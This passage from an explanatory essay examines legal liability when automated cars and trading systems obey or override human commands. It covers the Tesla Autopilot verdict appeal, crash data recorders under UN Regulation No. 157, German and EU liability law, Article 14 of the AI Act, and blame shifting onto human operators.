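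Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked that court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cut would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to roughly $170 million.

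The plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot's safety claims misled McGee and that defects led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). In a filing described on 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

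If the verdict stands, a maker could lose one case because its car obeyed the driver and another because its car didn't. These results wouldn't necessarily conflict, because McGee wasn't looking at the road and Anna was, and a car that checks where the driver is looking could treat them differently. Regulation No. 157 already requires cars to take this into account when setting the force needed to override the steering, but not when suppressing dangerous inputs.

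### Proving that the car refused

Anna's best evidence is in the data recorder that Regulation No. 157 requires in every car with automated lane keeping. The recorder must log each "reduction or suppression of driver input", as well as overrides, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions. Each entry has a date, a time and a way to identify the software version. Investigators must be able to read the entries after a serious crash, even if the car's main power supply has failed.

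The recorder's times need to be accurate only to within a second, in which Anna's car travels 28 metres. The recorder must also show the order of entries that have the same time, so the record can show whether she steered before or after the car began an emergency manoeuvre. But it needn't show how hard she steered or what the sensors had detected. She can therefore prove the refusal fairly easily, but to prove that it was a mistake she needs other data, which the maker may hold.

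Old entries eventually disappear. A note in the regulation equates 2,500 entries with about six months of use. If a car resists its driver's steering but doesn't crash, the driver may therefore have only a few months to get the record.

The United Nations regulation leaves access to the data up to national law, although the maker must explain how to read the data through the car's standard diagnostic port. In Germany, § 63a of the Road Traffic Act lets people with a claim obtain data from the car's keeper on changes of control between driver and system, requests to take over, and faults. It doesn't expressly mention suppressed steering, the entry that matters most, so the man's lawyer might have to ask a court for it.

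Driverless vehicles come under § 1g, which has a longer list of data to store. The keeper must store the manoeuvres that a supervisor approved, any commands and information sent to the car from outside, and the delay on the connection. Events that trigger storage include every intervention by the supervisor, accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves. Germany's vehicle authority can demand the data to supervise safety, and an injured person can demand the data they need for their claim.

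The list in § 1g doesn't include the car's reasons for rejecting a command. An investigator would see that the supervisor had set a manoeuvre and that the car hadn't carried it out, but would have to work out why. The keeper must also log when someone deactivated the system, but the Act doesn't mention failed attempts, so if a passenger presses a stop button and nothing happens, there may be no entry.

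### What changes in the European Union?

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive should make it easier to get evidence from makers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so two identical cars could fall under different rules. The Directive treats software as a product, and makers can be liable for defects they introduce through updates long after the sale.

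A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Both Anna and the man could claim for their injuries, and neither would have to prove that the maker was careless. Once they present a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure could help Anna more than the data recorder, because the maker's evidence may include what the sensors detected. If the maker refuses to disclose it, the court must presume that the car was defective. The court can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

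The maker has a defence if the defect results from complying with a legal requirement. That defence would probably fail here, because Regulation No. 157 permits but does not require the system to suppress the driver's input. The maker would have to defend that choice on its merits.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and to stop the system with a button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. The Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, so Article 14 doesn't directly bind carmakers, although its wording could otherwise forbid what Anna's car did. The European Commission must consider such requirements when it makes certain new rules under those laws, so Article 14 might affect later cars, perhaps with exceptions like those in Regulation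 No. 157.

Article 14 doesn't cover most trading systems either. The 2024 list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, but not trading shares. A simple limit on order size probably isn't AI under the Act, since people wrote the rule and the software only applies it.

### Who answers for a trading loss?

A trading firm answers to its regulators for its algorithms, and under the European rules it remains fully responsible for software it buys. When a designated person authorises a blocked order, the firm also answers for that decision. After Citigroup's mistaken basket order in 2022, for example, regulators penalised the firm.

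Britain also holds individual managers to account under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager if they prove that he or she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who knew that traders were raising their own limits and did nothing would risk a penalty, while one who had set up and tested sensible controls might not. Firms must also check every year that the staff who approve or monitor trading algorithms are fit for the job.

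The American market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls comply. The certification makes it harder for the chief executive to claim ignorance, but it is little help in identifying who approved a particular order.

Clients have much weaker claims than people hurt by cars. The revised Product Liability Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a client has to rely mainly on the contract and financial regulation. If a broker blocks a sensible order under a legally required limit, the client would usually have to show that the broker broke a promise or handled the order carelessly.

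Responsibility for a forced liquidation usually depends on whether the exchange followed its own terms. The client in the earlier example bought 1,000 contracts at $100 with a $10,000 deposit, and the exchange could close the position at about $94.74. Suppose a faulty price feed shows $94 for a few seconds while the real price stays above $97. The exchange sells at $94, leaving the client with $4,000. If the price then returns to $100, the mistake has cost the client about $6,000. If it falls to $90 instead, a correct liquidation would have happened anyway and left about $4,740, so the mistake cost only about $740.

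A client who only thinks the price would have recovered has no such claim. In the EU and Britain, providers of some leveraged products must close a retail client's positions once the margin runs low, so the provider may have had no choice. Automatic deleveraging is even harder to challenge, because the terms allow the exchange to close a profitable position. The client would have to show that the exchange misapplied its own queue, and the exchange may be the only one with a full record of it. Many crypto exchanges are also based abroad, so suing can cost more than the client lost.

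### Does the nearest person take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

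Compensation law mostly doesn't work like this, because injured people need someone who can pay. In Germany the keeper's insurer pays, in Britain the car's insurer will, and in Florida the maker often does. British law also gives the user-in-charge immunity from prosecution for how the car drives. Britain's rules for financial firms likewise shift some of the blame from the trader to the manager.

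Jurors in the Benavides case assigned McGee the other 67% of the responsibility. He had a good deal of control, since he had taken his eyes off the road while pressing the accelerator. The jurors could reasonably give him most of the blame without treating him as a scapegoat, so the verdict doesn't necessarily support Elish.

Her argument fits criminal law better. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some of the blame because she had been looking away from the road. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and federal investigators criticised the company's safety culture.

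It also fits parts of the German rules. The law presumes that Anna was at fault until she shows otherwise, and she probably can't use the no-fault claim that her own passenger would have. A technical supervisor may be similarly exposed. The supervisor must approve a manoeuvre that a driverless car proposes if the data are good enough to judge it and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger traffic. If the data were misleading, the company could say that the supervisor should have noticed, even though its own car supplied the data.

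If drivers take much of the blame when a car obeys them, makers have less reason to build cars that refuse. Suppose a maker pays 33% of the losses when its car obeys the driver, as in the Benavides verdict, and all of the losses when its car refuses. Suppose also that obeying leads to 90 crashes and refusing leads to 40, all equally costly. The maker then pays for the equivalent of about 30 crashes if the car obeys and 40 if it refuses, so the more dangerous design is cheaper for the maker. Punitive damages can reverse that result, but a maker can't easily predict them when designing the car.
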